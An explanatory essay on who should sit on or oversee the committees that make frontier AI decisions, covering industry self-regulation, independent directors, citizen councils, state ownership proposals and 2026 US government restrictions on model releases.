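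In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and were considering whether it should assess models itself.

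SAFA would operate without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. SAFA would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined.

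Stan writes that FINRA was the basis for this plan too. FINRA is a private non-profit whose by-laws divide its board seats between the industry and the public, and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Industry governors come from the firms that FINRA regulates, and small, mid-sized and large firms each elect some of them. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer.

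FINRA's board therefore combines two kinds of member. Firms elect some of the governors, who are close to representative members because small firms have their own seats, which stops large firms from speaking for the whole trade. The public governors are independent members. Investors, who lose money when brokers cheat them, have no seats of their own and must rely on the public governors' judgement. If SAFA copied this arrangement, people from outside the industry could outvote the AI companies, but nobody on the board would represent workers or the victims of an attack.

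The seats are only part of what makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't simply leave. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A body that three companies set up by agreement has no comparable legal powers or federal oversight, and any of the three could presumably withdraw. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

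The three companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories of its Accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. How closely these committees match the Oversight Board's idea of independence will depend on which directors the companies choose.

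Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, has continued to argue for outside involvement. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December he backed a set of principles that King Charles III helped bring about, and said they address questions which "cannot be left to technologists alone". But the principles give no outsider a vote, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they are not meant to shape a future system of regulation.

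### Access without a vote

On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", whether or not other companies did so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. People in the field call these outsiders embedded evaluators.

The offer could make independent committees less dependent on what the company's staff tell them. An evaluator with an employee's access could presumably look at a model during development and notice a problem that no one had reported. If she could report directly to the independent directors, they would also hear from someone the chief executive didn't appoint.

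But an embedded evaluator would have no vote, so if she found a dangerous capability, she couldn't stop the company from releasing the model the next day. Her influence would depend on whom she may tell, and a confidentiality agreement could limit her to the people who want to release the model.

The company could also end the arrangement. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, describes how social media companies did this. Luca Belli co-founded a machine learning ethics team at Twitter when platforms were starting to open their data to outside researchers. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by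 contrast, gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks.

Evaluators have asked for firmer terms. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems independently, published a letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, which more than 200 people signed. They want those conditions standardised, codified and enforced, according to Pielemeier (2026) in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. If a law or contract guaranteed access, embedded evaluators would work well alongside an independent committee, which would make its decisions using the facts they found.

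### November 2023

OpenAI has already had a board on which outsiders without a stake held real power, and that board lost a power struggle in November 2023. It had six members at the time. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were insiders. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of them held shares in OpenAI. The board had full legal control of the company, while Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

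On 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

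Critics' main objection to independent committees is that the groups left off them can still overturn their decisions. The board had no seats set aside for employees or investors, following the rule that people with a stake shouldn't judge. But it needed both groups to keep the company running, and they undid its decision in five days. A committee that can't enforce its decisions might be worse than none, since outsiders may rely on a safeguard that will fail.

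The episode is an imperfect test. The outsiders needed the vote of an insider, Sutskever, for a majority, and he later changed his mind. The decision was also about a person rather than a model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees who would leave over the loss of a chief executive might well accept a two-month delay to a release.

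Supporters of independent committees also reply that anyone with formal power, executive or outsider, needs some support from the people who can leave. If 700 engineers had refused to work for Altman, he could not have kept running the company either. They conclude that an independent committee has to win support before it uses its power. Giving public reasons, the third condition that Yoshino and Lemos set, is one way to do so. The 2023 board asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader based on one vague accusation. Better reasons might not have persuaded people with so much money at stake, but the board did not give them any to consider.

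Employees' power to leave can also work in favour of caution. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. In July 2026, according to Pielemeier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help buy time to deal with emerging risks. Many of them might support a committee that blocked a dangerous release. But some employees have little faith in committees alone. The Hill's *AI whistleblowers warn of dangers, call for transparency* reported that a group of AI company staff wrote in June 2024 that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not sufficient to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

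The employees' threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could have continued much the same research, beyond the reach of OpenAI's board. An industry-wide body could remove that option, since a team that changed employers to escape a ruling would face the same rules at the next company. FINRA can do this to brokers because membership is compulsory. SAFA could not yet do it to AI researchers, and Microsoft is not among the three companies planning SAFA.

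## The case for seats for affected groups

A committee of independent members may listen carefully to the people a model could harm, but it then decides without them. Some people object to this even if the committee decides well. They believe that people whose jobs or safety depend on a decision should help make it, through their own representatives on the committee. They argue that affected people are owed this role and that they know things experts don't.

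### The principle of affected interests

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out the moral case in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Under his principle of affected interests, everyone affected by a government's decisions has the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general rule for whom to include, though less convincing than it first looks. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that we usually let people who share a territory govern themselves together because their interests are linked, so the interests matter more than the territory.

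Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect their interests.
2. Frontier decisions seriously affect people outside the companies that make them.
3. Markets, courts and governments do not give those people an adequate say.
4. So the committees that make frontier decisions should include members who speak for them.

Hugging Face's experience is enough to establish the second step. The third is a factual claim that defenders of narrow committees dispute. The fourth doesn't strictly follow from the others, because people can have a say in decisions without sitting on the committee, for instance through a referendum or a binding contract.

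Dahl's principle was also about governments, and an AI company can't tax or imprison anyone. Supporters reply that the company still makes choices on other people's behalf. In October 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade if asked.

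A more practical version of the argument doesn't need Dahl. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that without meaningful public involvement, both the use of AI and its governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. A company could accept this out of self-interest. But if avoiding a backlash is the only aim, a seat that calms the public without changing any decision would do just as well, and Dahl's principle rules out such a seat.

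### The boundary problem

To apply the principle, someone has to list the people a decision affects. Political theorists call the difficulty of making this list the boundary problem, and it is especially severe for a frontier AI release.

Suppose a committee is considering a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Releasing it may expose hospitals to more attacks, while blocking it would deny companies a tool for repairing their own software. The two outcomes affect different people, but the committee's members have to be chosen before it decides. Goodin saw that the only consistent solution was to include everyone any available option might affect. He concluded that this would give almost everybody in the world a say in almost everything.

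If a board of seven had to represent the world's eight billion people, each director would speak for more than a billion of them. By this principle, a board of seven executives excludes nearly everyone, but so does a board that includes two union nominees and a patients' advocate. We can therefore use the principle to show that something is wrong with the all-executive board, but not that adding union nominees and a patients' advocate would fix it.

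Goodin accepted that a worldwide electorate was impractical and discussed substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. People who want narrow committees already favour these legal protections.

Other theorists shorten the list by giving a say only to people whom a decision binds. An AI company's decisions bind its staff and, through contracts, its customers. The company has no authority over patients in a hospital that hackers attack using its model, so this rule would leave out some of the people with the most to fear.

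### Weighing stakes and drawing lots

One reply is that people don't all need an equal say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Suppose a release would gain a million customers $10 each and cost 2,000 translators $20,000 each. The customers would win by 500 to 1 if each person had one vote, but the translators would win by 4 to 1 if votes were weighted by the money at stake, because the translators would lose $40 million in total and the customers would gain $10 million.

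This rule helps to choose members by favouring groups with a lot to lose, such as workers in an occupation that a model can perform, over the many people who would barely notice its release. But somebody has to measure the stakes first. If the company puts the chance of a serious attack on hospitals at 1 in 1,000 and its critics put it at 1 in 10, they disagree a hundredfold about how much weight that risk should give patients, which is the same disagreement the committee exists to settle. Weighting also doesn't help with the worst outcomes, since everyone has roughly the same stake in not dying in a catastrophe.

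For decisions that affect everyone, it is more natural to choose members by lot. One Project's *How to Make AI* recommends citizens' assemblies, which it compares to voluntary juries. A lottery selects a cross-section of ordinary people, who study the evidence before they decide. Each person has the same small chance of being picked, so nobody has to decide which groups most deserve a seat.

On a yes-or-no question, a group of 100 people chosen by lottery can easily differ from the public by up to ten percentage points. There is also about a 37% chance that it will contain nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they have to decide which ones, so they face the boundary problem again.

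A member drawn by lot doesn't speak for a constituency either. A nurse chosen this way has no duty to say what other nurses think. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* treats this as an advantage, arguing that a representative body can act as a "democratic adjudicator" between stakeholders and decide how much weight each of their voices should have. Under that model, translators and hospitals would give evidence, and the randomly selected members would judge it. This answers the boundary problem fairly well, but it gives the seats to a sample of the public instead of the affected groups.

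### What affected people know

A committee might also want a nurse or a call-centre worker, whether or not she has a right to a seat, because she would notice things that engineers miss. Upreti, in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, argues that the people who use AI systems can detect harms that developers and experts overlook, particularly when a bias involves a language, a regional practice or a local tradition. The union case is similar. According to Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, employees know how their work gets done, so they know what to ask an employer about a new system and which uses would make their labour less valuable.

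Both claims are plausible, but companies can collect much of this knowledge without giving anyone a seat. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, gathered principles for a model's behaviour from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic had written. Landemore cites this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* as evidence that public input can improve a model. None of the participants had a seat, so it is also evidence that the improvement doesn't require one.

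A survey also reaches more people than a committee can. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. One representative on a committee knows her own job and perhaps her colleagues' jobs, but may know no more about farming in Kenya than an engineer does.

Surveys work less well when the company doesn't know what to ask. Suppose pre-release tests show that a model makes small mistakes when converting drug doses in Hausa, a West African language. An English-speaking team might treat this as a translation problem. A Nigerian pharmacist would recognise the danger, but she can't comment on a confidential result she hasn't seen. She would need to read the committee's papers and ask questions, as an observer can. This is an argument for making her an observer, but not by itself for giving her a vote.

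The argument for a vote is that companies may already know what people want and ignore it. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In another poll, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. If executives have read those figures and carried on as before, another survey is unlikely to change their decisions. The polls are weaker evidence about particular decisions, however, because someone who wants a pause in general may still want to keep the model she uses at work.

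The argument from knowledge supports a voting seat only when the relevant knowledge depends on confidential material and the people in charge have reason to disregard that knowledge. A decision to release a model under commercial pressure could easily meet both conditions, while decisions about a chatbot's tone usually won't.

### A council with a place on the board

The clearest proposal for a seat is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of options for companies that train frontier models. It suggests a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public who rotate on and off. The council could gather views from around the world, perhaps with the help of AI, and turn them into proposals for the company's board. Its decisions could be binding or advisory. It could hold a seat on the board or, like Meta's Oversight Board, have a contract with the company.

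A council whose decisions were binding by contract would have more power, even without a board seat, than a council with a single vote on the board. The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't choose between these two arrangements, and presents its recommendations as starting points for experiments. It insists that the council be meaningfully independent of the company's leadership, but doesn't settle who would pick the members.

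It also proposes a stronger power, the golden share. An outside organisation committed to the company's values would hold a special share that let it stop the company if specified breaches of its mission occurred. The holder would use this veto to defend the mission, not to represent any affected group. Separate "evaluation juries" would score how severe a model's social effects are, but despite the name they would consist of experts.

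The options for employees include worker-run committees and board seats, as under codetermination in Germany. The proposal also describes Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that gave its employees' shares ten times the votes of ordinary shares when it went public in 2021.

The organisation itself warns that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a few of them stand to make a lot of money. Another weakness is that codetermination would give seats to people who work for Anthropic or OpenAI. The workers with most to lose may be translators or call-centre staff at companies that buy the model, and they would gain nothing from a seat elected by well-paid engineers.

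### Frazier's council of 100 citizens

Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar who commented on Anthropic's prospectus, would give the public a role entirely outside the company. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council. A model's constitution is the document setting out the values and rules its developer trains it to follow.

The council would have 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions but not write any. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would analyse the submissions and check how models trained on each constitution performed. If models became too capable for one of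 the three chosen constitutions, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three constitutions. It could decline and give up the contracts, and it could still sell models with different constitutions to other customers. Frazier expects few companies to decline, because the contracts are so valuable. He also thinks large firms and non-profits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

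He would not put these citizens on a company's board, because he thinks Meta's experiments show the limits of internal governance and of oversight by elites. Meta once let users vote on some of its policies, but turnout was too low for the votes to work. Its Oversight Board consists largely of lawyers, former officials and people from civil society, and has no direct connection to users. He adds that few people would want Congress to take over a platform's judgement about its own products. Procurement avoids this problem because the government only sets terms for what it buys. He also wants to avoid "participation washing", in which companies consult the public for show.

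The council would have less control over frontier decisions than its name suggests. A constitution governs how a model behaves, but a release committee decides whether the model should be available. The council could not halt a training run or shift computing power to safety research. A company could also submit its existing constitution, and if that were one of the three selected, the company would not have to change anything. CAISI would also have considerable influence, since it would help prepare the training materials and vet the options.

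### Consultation, conditions and organising

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026), who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, asks for less formal power. He wants governments and companies to consult the public routinely, using AI tools that help large groups find points of agreement. The public would define values and priorities, and experts would turn them into technically workable rules. He leaves implementation to experts partly because some matters, such as national security, have to stay out of public view. The same is true of many test results that a release committee sees. Rose mentions Frazier's council as a possible later step from public input towards public oversight.

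Rose's main evidence that consultation builds trust comes from Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, reported that citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. As Rose acknowledges, new digital tools were only part of what changed in those years. Taiwan also contained Covid-19 unusually well in 2020. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from consultation.

Consultation through AI also gives power to whoever runs the software. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* points out that any automated summary determines which views an institution sees. It recommends that people be able to trace a summary back to what participants said and contest it. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, raises a related problem, citing an investigation by The Economist of 25 frontier models. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values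 than those of the average respondent in a survey of 88 countries, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth.

 In some cases the models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth.

Landemore would still start with AI, because she thinks time is short. She proposes a worldwide consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services within months, then online discussions between people, and finally citizens' assemblies in every country that feed into a global one. These would produce a constitution for AI that no court could enforce, but that would have the kind of moral weight the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has gained. She turns to the AI companies because no government has two-way contact with so many people, but this leaves the companies in control of the first stage.

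Austin starts from the premise that any governance structure must be representative, transparent and accountable. A board seat for a union nominee could fail all three conditions if she represented few of the people affected, had to keep the discussions secret, and answered to nobody for her vote. The industry's planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI also meets these conditions poorly, and Austin considers it no more democratic than the federal disorder it is meant to make up for.

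New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that worker and community organisations need money and organisers before they can engage where key decisions are made. An unfunded group would struggle to make use of a seat, a negotiation or a public hearing. A representative on a release committee would need time to read technical reports and someone independent to explain them.

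Many proposals for workers concern the employer who buys an AI system, not the company that builds it. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes that companies with 500 or more employees give workers advance notice of any AI system that affects their pay, hours or conditions. Before introducing it, the employer would have to disclose its purpose, discuss the system with workers in good faith and answer their concerns in writing, but would still decide whether to use it. This may matter more to a warehouse worker than a representative at OpenAI, because her employer decides whether software sets the pace of her work.

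| Proposal | Who takes part | How they get their place | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, stakeholder council | Experts and members of the public | Not settled | Advise or bind the company, possibly with a board seat |
| Frazier, constitution council | 100 US citizens | By lot | Choose three constitutions for federal suppliers |
| Rose, public consultation | Members of the public | Depends on the format | Set values and priorities for experts to implement |
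| Landemore, global consultation | AI users, then citizens' assemblies | Open at first, selective later | Write a constitution without legal force |
| Commonplace, workplace consultation | Employees of large firms | Through their employment | Receive notice and reasons before AI is introduced |

Only the first of these could put someone on an AI company's board. Some advocates would rather not work through the companies. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) urges civil society to build its own alternative, arguing that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. On that view, anyone given a seat would still serve under rules the company controls.

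### Don't elected governments already represent the public?

One objection to all these proposals is that the public already has representatives. Voters elect the legislators who can regulate AI companies, and can vote them out if they do it badly. A citizen drawn by lot or a charity's nominee has no such mandate, and voters can't remove them.

Proponents mainly answer that legislation is too slow. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that focuses on workers, complained that nearly two years after a bipartisan Senate group published its roadmap for AI policy, the Senate had still not considered comprehensive legislation. Rose points to Colorado, which repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. One Project adds that lobbyists have learned to capture the political process.

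Frazier expects a large share of Americans to reflexively challenge any decision by Congress, because so few Americans trust it. Austin complains instead that the Trump administration has put its own preference for speed ahead of what voters want.

Passing a law doesn't necessarily give people a voice in later decisions. *Democratic AI governance framing a vision for Africa* notes that the European Union's AI Act gives individuals the right to an explanation and to complain, but has no mechanism for forming or reflecting citizens' views.

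These answers show that legislatures have done little, but they don't quite show that someone else should act in their place. Congress may be slow because Americans disagree about AI, and 100 citizens would bring the same disagreements. The losing side could challenge the citizens' choice of constitutions as readily as it challenges an act of Congress, and could also complain that it never voted for them.

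Elected governments represent only their own citizens, so they can leave out people whom the principle of affected interests would include. When Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on people in India without telling them, those people had no vote in the United States, where Microsoft and OpenAI were based. India's government could regulate the product within its borders, but it had no say in how the companies' joint safety board worked. Frazier's council would not represent them either, since all its members would be American. A stakeholder council with members from many countries could give such people some representation, provided the company gave it enough power to influence decisions.

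## The case for and against regulators and the state at the table

If elected governments already represent the public, one way to involve the public in an AI company is to involve the government. Unlike a union or charity, a government can also enforce its decisions. It can play three different roles. As an owner, it votes its shares and helps choose the directors. As an observer, it has a non-voting representative inside the company. As a regulator, it stays outside, makes rules and punishes companies that break them.

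In June 2026, a US senator proposed making the government half-owner of the big AI companies. That month, the Trump administration, acting from outside the companies, restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best evidence on observers is older and comes from nuclear power.

### Half the shares

On 18 June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond the few that build frontier models.

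Each company would pay a 50% tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the tax one-time in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill also taxes any shares the company issues later, including those it pays to staff, so new issues would not dilute the government's half.

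A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One commissioner would represent labour and another public safety or national security, while others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. Commissioners could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

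Sanders's office promises that the commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill doesn't contain that phrase, but it requires the commission to put as many representatives on each company's board as the commission's shares allow. These representatives must advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They may do so even when this harms the company, and nobody can sue them for it.

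The bill doesn't specify how many board seats half the shares would win, which depends on each company's voting rules. In a contested election at most large US companies, a shareholder can cast all its votes for each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. If the fund and private investors each hold 100 shares, but only 80 of the private shares vote, the fund's candidates win every seat by 100 to 80. If the company lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates, the fund would win about half the seats.

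Shareholders don't vote on releasing a model, so a fund with half the shares but only three of seven directors could lose every board vote on a release. The bill would be even harder to apply to Anthropic. It requires half of every class of shares, so the company would presumably have to issue a second copy of the Class T share, through which its trust elects most of the board. The bill has no rule for when the two holders disagree.

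Michael Jensen's objection to multiple aims also applies fully. The bill does not rank the five goals, so a government director could defend a risky release as good for solvency or oppose a safe one because it would eliminate jobs.

Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in August. A Senate candidate's platform, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), would avoid tied votes by setting democratic control of the board at "50%+1".

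### A stake without a seat

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested giving the US government a much smaller stake of 5% in OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). Under his proposal, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would give up the same share. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal would need Congress's approval, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

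Altman's version leaves out the board positions Sanders wants, as Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. The public would share in the profits but have no say in frontier decisions. The stake would also give the government a financial reason to dislike delays. If a long safety pause cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper.

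Sanders's plan has the same weakness on a larger scale. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a pause cut the fund's value by a tenth, each person's annual payment would eventually fall by about $100. Sanders told the Associated Press that "we're not going to lose any money" if the AI boom ends, which is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payments would lose income. The commission would at least have public safety among its goals, whereas a 5% holding with no votes would give the government a financial interest in the companies without any voting power to counter it.

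The Trump administration already holds stakes in other industries. It bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and Engadget reports that Trump stopped calling for Intel's chief executive to resign once the government had its stake. Critics of state ownership would predict this change of attitude, though one case proves little. The government also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that carries no equity but lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A golden share in an AI company could let the state block a release without giving it a share of the profits.

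### What the government did from outside

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models are skilled enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the first outside users.

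The order counts the review period back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public one, though news reports generally described the period as a month's review before public release. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three likely gaps: developers may decline to take part, the definition may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

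Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a mandatory export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, launched on 9 June, and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone.

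According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon.

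The Commerce Department let a limited group of trusted users use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk.

In the last week of June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House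 cleared a wide release for 9 July after technical tests and talks with the company's executives.

| | Review under the June order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding directive | Request |
| When it applied | Before release to trusted partners | Three days after Fable's launch | Before wide release |
| What the government decided | Which models qualify | Who could use the models | Which customers got the preview |
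| Length | Up to 30 days | 18 days | About two weeks |

### What a seat would add

A board seat would add very little to the government's power over the release of models. The government took two models off the market and chose the first customers for a third without having a seat. A government director on a board of seven would have had one vote in seven on those decisions.

A seat would add more on the other two kinds of frontier decision. An export control can limit who uses a finished model, but it can't move computing power into safety research. The review in the June order begins only when a model is close to release. A director could ask months earlier why a training run was going ahead before its monitoring was ready, and vote on the monitoring budget.

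She would also learn about problems sooner, though the Fable case suggests that early access isn't enough. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, but the directive still surprised the company. Officials who know a model well can help only if the officials who issue orders consult them.

A government director might also not be free to tell her own agency what she learned, even if it worried her, because directors normally owe their company loyalty and confidentiality. The Sanders bill relaxes the duty of loyalty for its representatives, but it does not give them a clear right to pass what they hear to a regulator.

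### Approving a model and then judging it

The main objection to giving a regulator a vote is that the regulator may later have to judge a decision it helped make. Suppose an official on a company's release committee votes to approve a model, and six months later criminals use it to shut down a hospital. Her agency now has to decide whether the company was careless. If it finds that the release was reckless, it also finds that its own official was reckless, and the company's lawyers will certainly bring up her vote. The public may also blame the agency for the attack, which gives the agency a second reason to conclude that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

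The US government has already come close to this position. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, a statement Anthropic could cite in its defense if the model later does serious harm.

As the Lutnick example shows, a regulator doesn't need a seat to face this problem. Any agency that licenses a product has to admit a mistake when it withdraws the licence. A seat makes the problem worse because a director decides jointly with the company, in private and on its terms. A licensing agency can publish its reasons, attach conditions and assign enforcement to different staff.

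Congress split up an agency over a similar conflict in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that the promotion was weakening the regulation. The new law abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a current test case for the objection. He joined the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force while the FTC was investigating the AI companies the Force deals with. He therefore helps the administration with AI policy while leading an agency that may have to take those companies to court, perhaps over the White House Accord.

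His position is milder than the one the objection describes, since joining the Force doesn't give him a vote on any company's releases. Nor is there any sign so far that his membership has softened the investigation, and Ferguson had earlier urged suspicion of AI companies that asked for antitrust permission to coordinate. But outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had. If the FTC closes its investigation, critics will suspect that he protected the administration's partners. If it sues, the companies may argue that the administration is using the case to pressure them.

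American law lets officials combine some roles. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state medical board could investigate a doctor and then rule on his case. The law is stricter about officials who seem to have made up their minds. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC ruling against a chain of finishing schools because the FTC's chairman had given a speech that appeared to prejudge the pending case. A regulator who had voted to approve a model would have taken a position far more clearly than that chairman did. She could step aside from any later case about the model, but her agency would then have to decide it without the official who knew the model best.

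### A government with its own aims

The objection so far assumes that the government wants what the public wants. Governments also want economic growth, military advantage and re-election, and any of these could make a state representative less cautious than the executives on the committee.

Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, compared with 30 in the final order (EY, 2026, *Trump administration executive action alert*). A director appointed by that administration might well have pressed a company to release sooner. In the same month, however, the administration delayed models from two companies,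 so its preference for speed had limits.

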